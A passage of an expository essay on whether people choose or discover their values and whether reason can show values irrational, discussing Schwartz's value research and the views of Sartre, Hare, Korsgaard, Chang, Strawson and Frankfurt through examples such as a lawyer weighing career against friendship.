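# How people come by their values, and whether reason can show that some are irrational

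## What it means for a value to be chosen, subconscious or irrational

A value is something a person treats as important over time and across situations, and uses to guide and judge choices. Honesty, wealth, a religious tradition and a friendship can all be values. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people choose their values or find them already in place, formed by drives, upbringing and habit, and about how far people can change them. They also disagree about whether reason can show that a value is irrational, or only that a belief underlying it is false.

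Suppose Anna, a lawyer, puts her professional standing above her friendships. When a client dinner falls on a friend's birthday, she goes to the dinner. Her father had the same priority, and she suspects she got it from him. If she is right, she knows where her priority came from, but she does not yet know whether she could give it up. She also does not know whether anything is wrong with it, since her father may have been a good judge of what matters.

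Whether a value was chosen and whether it is irrational are separate questions. A man whose family taught him that illness is weakness never chose that outlook, yet his doctor can tell him that it rests on a mistake about how infections heal. Someone else could spend a weekend weighing the alternatives and then decide to devote his life to owning the county's largest collection of bottle caps, sacrificing his daughter's schooling to do it. Most people would call that foolish, and choosing it deliberately doesn't make it wiser. Most parents never decided to love their children, and few people count that against the love. The history of a value may still be evidence about its merits, for instance if the process that produced it tends to produce mistakes, but showing this takes a further argument.

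### Desire, preference, caring and valuing

Desire is the broadest of these notions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes several theories of it. On the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Others explain desire in terms of pleasure at the prospect, the thing's appearing good, its pull on attention, or its role in reward-based learning. A desire can be as slight as wanting a cup of tea. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, and a person can have one without caring about either thing. Decision theorists have proved that a large enough set of consistent pairwise preferences, including preferences between gambles, determines how strongly the person prefers each thing.

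Caring is a lasting emotional and motivational investment in something, whether or not one judges it to be good. According to the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, someone who cares about a friend promotes the friend's welfare for its own sake, notices what affects it, and feels fear when it is in danger and relief when the danger passes. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known theorist of caring, explains the human will largely in terms of it. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that to care about something is to value it, that caring cannot be reduced to belief, desire or emotion, and that some animals can care.

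Philosophers disagree most about valuing, and in particular about whether a person who values something must judge it good. Michael Smith equated valuing with believing valuable. David Lewis equated it with desiring to desire. Samuel Scheffler combined several elements, and Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists the four conditions that Scheffler places on valuing something non-instrumentally:

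1. a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy;
2. a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it;
3. a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate;
4. a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

The first condition, believing that something is valuable, is not enough for valuing it. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, Zhang describes a music lover who has studied death metal and judges it good of its kind, but decides after several concerts that the music is not worth the headaches. She believes death metal is valuable but does not value it.

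Kubala argues that people can also value something without believing it is good. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. His disappointment seems to him entirely fitting, yet when asked, he still says that following football is not a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler might reply that Rafael really values the buzz of the tournament, which he does think is good. Kubala answers that if Rafael keeps following the matches once the crowds have gone, he values football. The defender might instead say that Rafael implicitly believes football is good. Kubala replies that the only grounds for attributing this belief to him would be the emotions and habits it is supposed to help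 explain. This is a good reply to someone who invents a belief to save a theory, but it is less effective against someone who holds that experiencing one's disappointment as fitting already amounts to seeing the thing as good. Kubala concedes that this may be true of some cases.

The disagreement affects whether reason can criticise values. If valuing something always includes judging it good, reason can examine whether that judgement is true for every value. If people like Rafael exist, some values include no such judgement, and a critic has to find fault with them in another way.

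A person values a final value for its own sake and an instrumental value as a means to something else. The same thing can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Kubala's test for a purely instrumental value is whether the person would give it up without a sense of loss if its benefits were available in some other way. One might ask Anna, for example, whether she would miss her standing if she could have the income, the security and her father's approval without it.

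Final and instrumental valuing are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) points out that people seem to cherish an heirloom for its own sake even though they do so only because of whose it was, and that a cyclist may love a bicycle for the same design that makes it useful for winning races. Emotion does not separate the two kinds of valuing either, since people get angry at a car they value only for transport. Tenen proposes that a person who values one thing for the sake of another takes on certain reasons because they want the first to contribute to the second. By that standard, Anna's ambition could be partly final and partly instrumental, and she might not know how much of each.

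### How psychologists measure values

Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value* that most psychologists distinguish "value", a quality of objects, from "values", the broad goals, principles or ideals that people consider important, and study the second. In *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz's Theory*, Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues judge the dominant framework for studying values to be that of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes values as beliefs strongly linked to feeling. They refer to desirable goals, apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance. The trade-off among several values guides what a person does more than any single value does.

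Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Nine of these values fall into four categories.

| Group | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | power (status, control over people and resources); achievement (success through demonstrated competence) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
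| Openness to change | self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Conservation | security; conformity; tradition |

The tenth, hedonism, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges all ten in a circle in which neighbours have similar motives and opposites conflict. Self-enhancement lies across from self-transcendence. His example of a conflict, in which pursuing success gets in the way of helping others who need it, nearly describes Anna. Analyses of 64,271 respondents in 210 samples from 67 countries support the distinction between the ten values.

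The questionnaires differ in what they ask people to do. Milton Rokeach's older survey has respondents rank two sets of 18 abstract values by importance. The Schwartz Value Survey has them rate how important each of 56 items is as a guiding principle in their lives. Because people with little schooling found the rating task hard, Schwartz also devised short portraits of people with particular goals, such as a woman who wants to be very successful and likes to impress others. Respondents tick one of six boxes to show how similar they are to each person, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Some people call nearly everything important, so researchers correct each person's answers for that person's average and study relative priorities. The two Schwartz instruments agree only moderately. Among Israeli students, the correlation between scores on the two was 0.60 for power and 0.44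 for conformity.

All these methods depend on what people report. *Personal values in human life* (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017) describes personal values as subjective, reflecting what people think and state about themselves. Schwartz addresses the worry that respondents pay lip service to values they do not hold. He notes that the scores relate in the expected ways to voting, choice of medical specialty and delinquent behaviour, among other things, and that in Finland and Israel a tendency to give socially desirable answers was unrelated to reporting that values are important. This is decent evidence that the scores measure something real, but it does not show that a questionnaire can detect values people are unaware of holding. A high rating for achievement also does not show whether the person wants success for its own sake.

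### Direct and indirect control

A person has direct control over an attitude if she can change it at once by deciding to. Indirect control takes time and works through actions, attention or surroundings. Philosophers have worked out this distinction most carefully for belief. Doxastic voluntarism is the thesis that people can control their beliefs voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) follows William Alston in distinguishing four grades of control.

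Alston grades the control people have over their actions and beliefs, starting with the most direct. People can picture a pink elephant just by deciding to. Turning on a light is nearly as quick, but the electricity has to be flowing. Similarly, a person can acquire a belief about the first word on page three of a book by opening the book and looking. The next grade covers long projects, such as learning an instrument, or changing what one reads and whom one spends time with in order to come to a particular view. The last grade is mere influence. For example, someone visits relatives with different politics, with no plan to change her mind, and later finds that her opinions have changed. Alston also seems to place here the person who accepts Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God and attends mass as Pascal advised, but may never come to believe.

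Most contemporary philosophers reject direct control over belief, but hardly any deny indirect control. The same view does not automatically apply to values. One reason people cannot believe at will is that beliefs have to fit the evidence, and it is disputed whether values have to fit anything comparable. Anna can decide at five o'clock to skip the client dinner, which is direct control over an action. It is less plausible that she can simply decide to care more about her friend than about her standing. She could more plausibly change what she cares about indirectly, by seeing her friends every week for a year and resigning from a committee or two, after which she may find that law firm rankings interest her less.

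How a person acquired a value also doesn't settle whether they can change it now. Someone may be able to give up a value they absorbed in childhood after a year's effort, but be unable to give up one they adopted deliberately, for example by joining a religious order. "Anna chose her values" could therefore mean that she decided to adopt them, or that she could give them up but doesn't.

### Three senses of "subconscious"

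A value is subconscious when it influences a person without their awareness or deliberate intention, and this can happen in three ways.

A value may be subconscious in the sense that it formed without deliberation. Anna never considered whether standing should come before friendship, and she suspects she picked up that priority at home. Much of what people value is probably subconscious in this sense, including values they can name and defend well.

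A person may also be unaware of a value when it influences a choice. *Understanding values* (Schwartz 2022) treats this as the normal case. Values rarely have a conscious impact on everyday decisions, and people become aware of them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. Philosophers allow for something similar with desires. They distinguish standing desires, which currently play no role in a person's mind, from occurrent desires, which do, and a person need not notice an occurrent desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose desire for a new inkstand has no effect on his thoughts or feelings but makes him move clumsily and break the old one. Anna may likewise accept the client's invitation without reflection, and realize what she wanted only when her friend complains.

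In the remaining sense, a value is hidden from introspection, so the person looks for it and does not find it, or sincerely reports a different one. This is a much stronger claim. Early in the tournament, Rafael has not noticed that he values football, but a remark from a friend would be enough to show him. Such a remark would not reveal a hidden value. The cause of a value can be hidden even when the value is not, which is closer to Anna's position. She knows that she puts standing first, but she only suspects why, and her suspicion could be wrong. None of the three senses requires Freud's theory of the unconscious, in which the mind keeps unacceptable drives out of awareness by repressing them.

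### Four senses of "irrational value"

People who call a value irrational may be making any of four charges, and each calls for different evidence.

The simplest way a value can be irrational is by resting on a false belief. Anna may put her work first because she thinks her friends will still be there once she has established her reputation. If two of them have already stopped calling, she is wrong, and learning this might change her priorities. Philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in the value or only in the belief.

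A value may instead be structurally irrational, meaning that it clashes with the person's other attitudes. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, explains structural rationality as having attitudes that fit together, such as consistent beliefs. Anna would lack it if she preferred standing to friendship, friendship to health, and health to standing, since her preferences would run in a circle. The charge is limited, because a wicked person can be coherent. Someone who intends to take revenge and believes that he must use poison to do so is incoherent if he does not intend to use poison, but it does not follow that he has a reason to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives this as a motive for separating the demands of coherence from the question of what reasons people have, because otherwise merely having an immoral attitude could generate reasons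 for further immoral attitudes.

A third charge is that the value would not survive informed reflection. Anna might have no false beliefs or inconsistent preferences and still never have pictured in detail what it is like to be seventy without close friends. According to a full-information account, a desire is rational, or its object good, if the person would want the object when fully and vividly informed. Anna's ranking fails this test if it would reverse once she had taken all this in, and passes if it would stay the same, whatever her friends think of it.

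Finally, a critic may say that the object is not worth wanting. This is a charge of substantive irrationality, which means wanting something there is no reason to want, however consistent one's attitudes are. Whether the charge makes sense depends on where reasons come from. Parfit (2001) distinguishes desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from a person's desires or aims, from value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. On a value-based theory, a critic can tell Anna that standing is not worth wanting beyond a certain point, but on a desire-based theory this criticism applies only if it connects with something else she wants.

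Hubin (1991) sorts these charges by whether they could show that a desire is *intrinsically* irrational. A desire is intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality depends on no contingent fact about the person who has it, such as her beliefs or her other desires. Charges of false belief and incoherence depend on such facts. So does the reflection test, because its result depends on how this particular person would respond to the facts. That leaves the charge that the object is not worth wanting, which is the charge David Hume's argument about the limits of reason is meant to block.

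## The view that values are chosen

Voluntarism is the view that an act of will can make something a value or a reason for a person. In the oldest version, the will is God's, so if God commands people not to eat hoofed animals, the command itself gives them a reason not to. Later philosophers attributed the same power to human beings. Most philosophers think instead that people discover their reasons, which depend either on what they want or on what is worth wanting. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls voluntarism the "runt of the litter" among theories of what gives reasons their authority, but defends a version of it in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*.

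### Choosing when principles run out

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940, by going to England to join the Free French. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother, grieving over both, lived only for her surviving son. He would certainly help her if he stayed, whereas going would serve a whole nation but might mean spending the war in a Spanish camp or filling in forms.

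Sartre argues that nothing the student could consult would settle the matter. Christian teaching required him to love his neighbour, but did not specify whether his mother or his country came first. Kant's ethics required him to treat people as ends and never as means, but either choice risked treating someone as a means. The student proposed to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre objected that he could find out only by staying whether he loved his mother enough to stay, so the feeling could not guide him. Asking for advice would not help either, because the student already knew roughly what Sartre would say. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

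Sartre thinks all values depend on choice. He argues that a craftsman makes a paper-knife for a purpose, but no God designed human beings, so nothing fixes in advance what they are for. Most people, however, do not remember choosing their values. Sartre replies that a conscious decision, such as to marry or to join a party, usually expresses "a prior and more spontaneous decision". In *Being and Nothingness* (1943) he calls this the person's fundamental project, an overall way of relating to the world that shows in everything they do. He gives the example of a hiker who gives in to tiredness while companions who are just as tired walk on. The hiker could have gone on too, but only by changing how he relates to his body and his surroundings, and much else about himself. By the time people deliberate, the project has largely settled what they will count as a reason.

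R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in *The Language of Morals* (1952) without relying on tragic cases. He imagines a man who can foresee all the effects of every action open to him but has no principles yet. Foresight alone would not tell him what to do. If he picked an action because of its effects, he would be starting to form a principle about which effects to bring about. Real people begin with principles that others taught them, but sooner or later they meet a case that a principle does not fit. Someone whose parents taught her never to lie may have to decide whether to deceive an enemy in wartime. If she decides that she should, she has added an exception that covers every similar case. Hare calls this a decision of principle.

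He also argues that justification has to end in such a decision. To justify an action completely, a person would have to describe its effects, the principles it follows, the effects of following them, and eventually a whole way of life. If a listener understood all this and still asked why she should live like that, there would be nothing left to tell her, and she would have to decide for herself.

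Hare and Sartre are probably right that justifications come to an end, but it does not follow that they end in a choice. For example, a person's final justification may be that she loves her mother, and she may never have chosen to love her.

### Reflection and practical identity

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard (1992) tries to explain why the will has to be involved. In her account, other animals simply act on their impulses, but people can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once they ask, the impulse is not enough to settle what they do, and neither is a stronger one, because they can question that too. They need a reason, and they have one when they can reflect on the impulse and endorse acting on it.

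A person needs some standard for endorsing an impulse. For Korsgaard, that standard is a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a nurse, a Catholic or someone's brother can be a practical identity. Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift wants to go home, and a patient calls out. If she thinks no decent nurse would leave now, she has a reason to stay, and by leaving she would give up a little of who she takes herself to be. People do not invent most of these identities, since they are born into families and drift into jobs. But according to Korsgaard, an identity gives a person reasons only while she endorses it, and she could stop endorsing it. This account is easier to believe than one based on a single original choice, because it allows a value to come from outside and still depend on the person's will.

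Korsgaard adds that one identity, being human, is not optional. Because people are reflective, they cannot act without reasons, and they would have no reasons without some conception of who they are. They need such a conception because they are human, so anyone who acts must value her own humanity. Korsgaard concludes that human beings are valuable and that Enlightenment morality is true.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel (1996) asks why a reflective person has to endorse or reject anything, when she could watch her unreflective self carry on. He also asks why, if she does decide, she must look for reasons, which apply generally. Sartre's claim that refusing to choose is also a choice is a fair answer to the first question as far as action goes, but not stopping an impulse is different from endorsing it. Rafael follows football while thinking it a waste of time. He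 has noticed his interest and declined to endorse it, but he still cares about the results. If he really values football, people can value things they do not endorse, and Korsgaard has at most explained how people's values come to give them reasons.

### Commitment when options are on a par

Chang gives the will a smaller role than Sartre, Hare or Korsgaard do. She thinks that people can create reasons, but only when the reasons they already have don't settle what to do. As part of her case, she argues that this happens often and that these cases are not ties.

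In Chang (2013), *Grounding practical normativity*, a woman called Jane is choosing between a career as a painter and one on Wall Street. Suppose she thinks it over for months and concludes that neither career is better than the other. She might infer that they are equally good. Chang's small-improvement argument, which she sets out in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), is meant to show that this would be a mistake. Applied to Jane, with an extra $1,000 a year added to the bank's offer, it goes like this:

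1. Painting is not better than banking, and banking is not better than painting.
2. Banking with the extra $1,000 is better than banking without it.
3. Banking with the extra $1,000 is still not better than painting.
4. If painting and banking were equally good, anything better than banking would also be better than painting.
5. So painting and banking are not equally good.

The third step needs examining. If two piles of coins are worth exactly the same, adding a penny to one makes it worth more than the other. But someone torn between art and finance, as Jane is, would find it odd to hear that an extra $1,000 in one career had settled the matter. So neither career is better, and they are not equal either.

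Sometimes one career is better and a person in Jane's position cannot tell which. But the same pattern turns up where there is little to be ignorant of. A person can find that a cup of tea tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of coffee, and that a slightly better cup of tea still does not taste better than the coffee. John Broome defends another explanation, that "better" is vague, so in cases like Jane's there is no sharp fact about which option is better. Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case by stipulation, for instance by deciding to count a man with thinning hair as bald, and that choosing a career does not seem like that.

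Chang thinks the two careers can be compared, which the argument so far leaves open. A miserable, badly paid job in a bank would clearly be worse than painting, so the two are comparable. If that job is improved a little at a time, it eventually becomes the one Jane has been offered. Chang argues that no small improvement could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so the job Jane has been offered must also be comparable with painting. This is more open to doubt than the small-improvement argument, because it resembles the fallacious argument that taking away one grain at a time never destroys a heap. If it works, there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which Chang calls being "on a par".

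In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang explains how two options could be neither equal nor one better than the other by comparing the pleasure of a bungee jump with that of a hot bath. The two pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and there is no exact rate for trading one against the other. Given any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, but Chang sees no reason to assume that pleasures, or careers, have the same structure.

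People tend to treat such choices differently from ties. Someone who cannot decide between two cans of soup just picks one, but someone who cannot decide between two careers usually keeps deliberating, even when she is practically certain that she has weighed everything. Chang's explanation is that she can still affect the answer by committing herself. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) gives the example of a boyfriend, Harry, who needs a kidney. If you commit yourself to Harry, you may then have a special reason to give him one of yours, even if you had none before. When you commit yourself, you put yourself behind a consideration and so make it a reason for you, somewhat as parents make "Winston" their baby's name by calling him that.

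Chang calls the resulting theory hybrid voluntarism, because it combines reasons that people create with "given" reasons that they do not. Given reasons take priority. A person can create a reason only when her given reasons have run out, either because the options are on a par or because one is better by no definite amount, and a created reason can never reverse what the given reasons favour. Suppose you could spend a bonus on a faster laptop or give it to Oxfam. If the given reasons favour Oxfam, committing yourself to the laptop's speed narrows the difference, but you still ought to give the money away. If the two options are on a par, your commitment may give you more reason to buy the laptop than to donate.

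A commitment in Chang's sense need not be conscious. Jane may think of herself as a free spirit and believe that she should paint, when she has in fact committed herself to financial security and so has most reason to become a banker. This helps explain why people do not remember choosing their values, but it makes the view harder to test. Chang distinguishes being committed to the law from drifting into it because one comes from a long line of lawyers, and she requires that a commitment be something a person *could* decide to make. But it is still unclear what evidence would distinguish Jane's unconscious commitment from a strong desire for security picked up from her parents.

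### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Charles Taylor made one of the best-known objections to Sartre in "Responsibility for Self", an essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Taylor points out that people judge some of their own desires as noble and others as cowardly or petty. He calls this strong evaluation, and asks whether it could come from a radical choice, one made without reasons. He thinks Sartre's own example of a student torn between his mother and his country shows that it could not. The dilemma is painful because both have a claim on the student. If his choice had created these claims, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void, and he could create an equally painful dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream.

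Taylor then removes the war from the example. A man wonders whether to stay with his ailing mother or take a holiday on the Riviera. He can choose to go, but it is much less clear that he can choose whether he ought to stay. If he has no prior standard, he may just find himself doing one thing or the other, and Taylor doubts that this is a choice at all. If he becomes more convinced, as he thinks about it, that he owes it to her to stay, he is coming to see an obligation. A choice of values is therefore arbitrary unless it rests on a prior standard, in which case it is not radical.

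Sartre could reply that the two claims weigh on the student because of his fundamental project, but then the same question arises about the project. Sartre accepts that the choice of a project rests on nothing, and calls it absurd in the sense that all reasons come into being through it. He denies that this makes moral choice capricious, since nobody complains that a painter follows no rules laid down beforehand. But the comparison supports Taylor more than Sartre. A painter who invents a new style has usually looked at many pictures and can tell when a canvas is not working, so she has standards even if she could not write them down.

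Hare answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that it is odd to call a decision arbitrary when the person has considered everything on which she could base it. That is a good answer to someone who thinks she decided carelessly, but it does not explain how her knowledge of the two ways of life bears on the decision. If one of them strikes her as worthier, she is already using a standard, and if neither does, knowing more about them will not help her choose.

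Korsgaard avoids arbitrariness by accepting a standard that nobody chooses. A person can test her particular identities against her humanity, which she must value to act at all. She can give up nursing or Catholicism, but she can't decide what counts as a good reason for doing so. Korsgaard's theory is therefore more about what a reflective person must endorse than about radical choice.

Chang also accepts standards that nobody chooses, since given reasons decide which options are on a par. She admits that the choice between such options has no further basis. She thinks it makes no sense to ask what reason Jane had to commit to security rather than art, just as it makes no sense to ask what reason a startled person had to flinch rather than laugh. Taylor could say that Jane has simply thrown herself one way, like the student. Chang would have to reply that the difference comes after the choice,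 because Jane then has a reason she did not have before.

That answer works only if the reason Jane creates binds her. If she can create it at will, she can apparently cancel it at will, and a reason that disappears whenever she wants to ignore it hardly binds her. Chang replies in *Three Dogmas of Normativity* that ordinary reasons can disappear too. A long depression might destroy someone's passion for philosophy, and with it her desire-based reason to study the subject. Even if a pill could remove the passion instantly, the reason would still have been binding until she took it. This shows that a binding reason need not be permanent, but it does less to answer the particular worry about commitments, which is that the person they are supposed to bind can also release herself.

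### The regress of earlier values

Even if people have a basis for choosing their values, one can ask where that basis came from. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that this question has no satisfactory answer. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they value. To be truly responsible for their actions, they would therefore have to be responsible for how they are, which would require having consciously chosen to be that way. But a reasoned choice about how to be requires principles to choose by. They would need to have chosen those principles too, using still earlier ones, and so on without end.

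Strawson also makes this argument without the infinite series. Heredity and early experience give people their initial character. Someone may later try to become more generous and succeed, but her initial character explains both why she wanted to change and how far she succeeded. If random events also shaped her, that would not make her responsible for her character, since she is not responsible for those events either.

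Strawson argues against a very strong kind of responsibility, the kind that would make it intelligible for God to punish people justly with eternal torment. He allows that people can change themselves, so a voluntarist can accept his conclusion and still hold that people choose some of their values. Hartman rejects the conclusion. He argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that responsible people must have created themselves. Neither response removes the regress. If choosing a value well requires other values, nobody can have chosen all of their values. Agnes Callard's problem of self-creation, about how people can acquire values they do not yet have, begins from much the same difficulty.

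The regress is most damaging to Sartre's view. Strawson cites him as believing that people are responsible for what they are, and notes that Sartre later found his earlier claims about freedom incautious. Sartre can stop the regress by saying that the first choice rests on no principles. But a "spontaneous" decision made before any deliberation is not the conscious, reasoned choice that Strawson thinks responsibility requires, and it is hard to see why a person would be more responsible for it than for her upbringing. Hare's view is more plausible if it describes adults, who revise some of the principles they were taught in light of others. His stronger claim, that everything ultimately rests on a decision, is open to the regress because the first decision would not be based on any principle.

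Korsgaard ends the series with humanity, which people have without choosing it. Chang thinks one can still ask what reason anyone has to meet the requirements of being a rational agent. Korsgaard answers that people cannot help acting, and that acting involves being guided by those requirements. Chang objects that something can be unavoidable and still need a reason. Perhaps people cannot help making invidious comparisons between one another, as Rousseau thought, but one can still ask whether they have any reason to. The two cases are not quite alike, though, because a person can disapprove of her invidious comparisons and try to make fewer of them, while trying to stop being an agent would itself be an action.

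Chang's own theory begins with given reasons, so it does not need a first choice. If someone asks why Jane should commit herself rather than toss a coin, Chang can say that it is good for people to help determine what they have reason to do. Strawson's question still applies to what Jane commits to. Either her earlier character explains why she committed herself to security, or nothing does. Chang can accept this, because she claims only that people create some of their reasons. Her claim becomes narrower still if Harry Frankfurt is right about volitional necessity, in which people cannot bring themselves to stop caring about something.

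### Whether willing could justify anything

If willing can create reasons, it seems that people could create reasons for anything they liked. Samuel Clarke raised this objection against Thomas Hobbes in the early eighteenth century, and G. A. Cohen raised it against Korsgaard. In Cohen's example, a Mafioso wholeheartedly wills to follow the code he lives by. If his will is the source of his reasons, he apparently has sufficient reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps.

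Sartre can say little against this. He insists that a person who chooses for himself chooses for everyone, but a sincere Mafioso might be happy for everyone to live by the code. Hare requires people to apply their principles to all similar cases, including those in which they would be the victim. This would stop most gangsters, though Hare admitted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that it would not stop a fanatic willing to suffer for his ideal. Korsgaard replied to Cohen that if the Mafioso reflected far enough, he would find that his code matters to him only because he values his own humanity, and that this commits him to valuing other people's. But a man can consistently think that his humanity matters to him and his rival's matters to his rival. Korsgaard therefore needs a further argument that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his rival's, and many critics doubt that she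 has one.

Chang gives the simpler reply that the Mafioso's given reasons already count decisively against shooting his rival, and no commitment can reverse them. She accepts that by willing it he may give himself slightly more reason to shoot than he had before, but she does not think this matters, since it is easy to have *a* reason to do something. Some people will think even this concedes too much. A more important problem is that her reply needs given reasons to be grounded in facts about what is good or worth doing, as she prefers. If they came only from people's desires, a Mafioso with the right desires might have most reason to shoot before he willed anything. Her version of the view that values are chosen therefore survives the objections best, but it relies on some values that are not chosen.

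If Chang is right, and standing and friendship are on a par for Anna, she can give herself most reason to put one of them first by committing herself to it. This is so even if her father's example explains why she leaned that way. But if the reasons she already has favour her friends, she cannot make it right to put her standing first by deciding to be the kind of lawyer who does.

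## The view that values are found in us

According to the opposing view, people find out what they value, somewhat as they find out that they are afraid of heights. Frankfurt (2004) defends a version of this view in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, a pair of lectures at Stanford. He agrees with Korsgaard that people differ from other animals because they can reflect on their own desires. But he thinks that anyone who asks what to care about has to start from what she already cares about, and that she cannot give up the most important of these things at will.

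### Stepping back from a desire

Frankfurt begins with this capacity for reflection. Someone who notices that she is envious can disapprove of her envy and want not to act on it. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for a creature that does not care which of its desires it acts on, and he thinks that small children and animals are wantons. *Wholehearted Love* (Jech 2009) compares a wanton with a heroin addict who wants to resist his addiction. Both may end up injecting themselves, but only the addict has tried to resist and failed.

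Frankfurt thinks that a desire gives a person a reason to act only if she identifies with it, or sides with it. He imagines a father who loves his son but is suddenly seized by a desire to kill him. Firing a pistol at the boy would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to fire. Some philosophers would say that he does have a reason, but that much stronger reasons outweigh it. Frankfurt's description seems more accurate, since the father does not weigh the desire at all.

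People usually identify with their desires effortlessly, accepting most of them without noticing and some only with resignation. Caring about something also requires wanting to go on wanting it. A woman may want to flick a crumb off the table and not object to the desire, but she would not miss it if it vanished. If she cared about something, she would try to revive her interest when it began to fade.

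### Whether anything is important in itself

Frankfurt holds that things are important to people only because of what they care about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. He argues that nothing is important in itself, as follows:

1. Something that made no difference to anything would not be important.
2. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
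3. To know whether a thing is important, one must therefore already know whether the difference it makes is important, and the same question arises about that difference.
4. This cannot go on for ever, so judgements of importance must rest on something other than further judgements of importance. The only candidate is what people actually care about.

The second step is doubtful. A drug that relieves a child's agony is important because of that relief, but the relief does not seem to need a further effect to be important. Frankfurt would ask how anyone could establish this, and his opponent may have no answer except that it is obvious. But Frankfurt's own series also ends in something he does not justify, which is what people happen to care about. His conclusion also concerns what is important *to* someone. A critic could agree that Anna's standing is important to her because she cares about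 it, and still think that she cares about it too much.

In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt argues that the question of how to live is circular, because asking it requires criteria for a better life, and adopting such criteria already answers it. In *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, Moran (2007) replies that every inquiry begins this way. Scientists start with unproved beliefs and standards, and later revise some of them. Frankfurt is right that people must begin with what they care about, but they could later reject some of it.

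### Love and volitional necessity

Frankfurt describes love as a kind of caring in which a person is concerned for the good of something for its own sake and would accept no substitute for it. People can love a tradition or an ideal as well as a person. He writes that love "is not a conclusion." Children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love does not usually come from noticing how exceptional the children are. Once parents love a child, the child's need for help is a reason for them to help.

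Frankfurt thinks the same is true of the desire to stay alive. Bernard Williams suggested that people have a reason to go on living because they have projects they care about. Frankfurt replies that this fits only people who are seriously depressed. Everyone else, he says, looks for worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored.

Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessity" for cases where a person cannot bring herself to do certain things or to stop caring about something. An addict may be just as unable to resist his craving, but it overpowers him against his will. The lover is wholeheartedly behind her love and would not try to weaken it, so Frankfurt does not regard it as coercing her. To keep the contrast simple, he stipulates that a lover never has doubts. He admits that often we can say only that part of a real person loves something and part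 does not.

People can still make mistakes about what to love. They may learn that pursuing success is taking away their peace of mind, that the person they love is not who they thought, or that they never cared about something as much as they believed. Frankfurt thinks there is nothing else to get right once they have corrected mistakes like these. In answer to Hume, he does call a few preferences irrational, because no normal person could bring herself to act on them.

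### Responsibility for an unchosen character

Aristotle thought that people are partly responsible for their characters because their voluntary actions helped to form them. Frankfurt thinks people become responsible by *taking* responsibility, whoever or whatever formed their characters. A man takes responsibility for his quick temper if he accepts it as part of who he is. If he instead renounces it and struggles conscientiously against it, he is no longer responsible for its persistence, even if he cultivated it in his youth.

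This offers a way out of Strawson's regress, since the man can take responsibility for his character without having chosen it. Strawson could point out that whether the man accepts his temper or renounces it depends on what he is already like. Frankfurt grants this, but he thinks that people are free when they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by, and that causes going back before their birth limit their power but not their freedom.

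The drawback of this answer is that it makes the history of an attitude irrelevant, even when that history is sinister. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman devoted to his business and completely satisfied with being devoted to it. Davenport, in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, notes that Frankfurt held that even implanted attitudes of this higher-order kind keep their authority for the person who has them. Frankfurt would therefore have to say that the woman's devotion is her own, though most people would first want to know how she came by it.

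### Nietzsche's competing drives

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people's values express their drives, and that people know so little about these drives that they can barely name even the cruder ones. He scattered these remarks across many books of aphorisms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* points out that any systematic theory of drives attributed to him is therefore partly a reconstruction.

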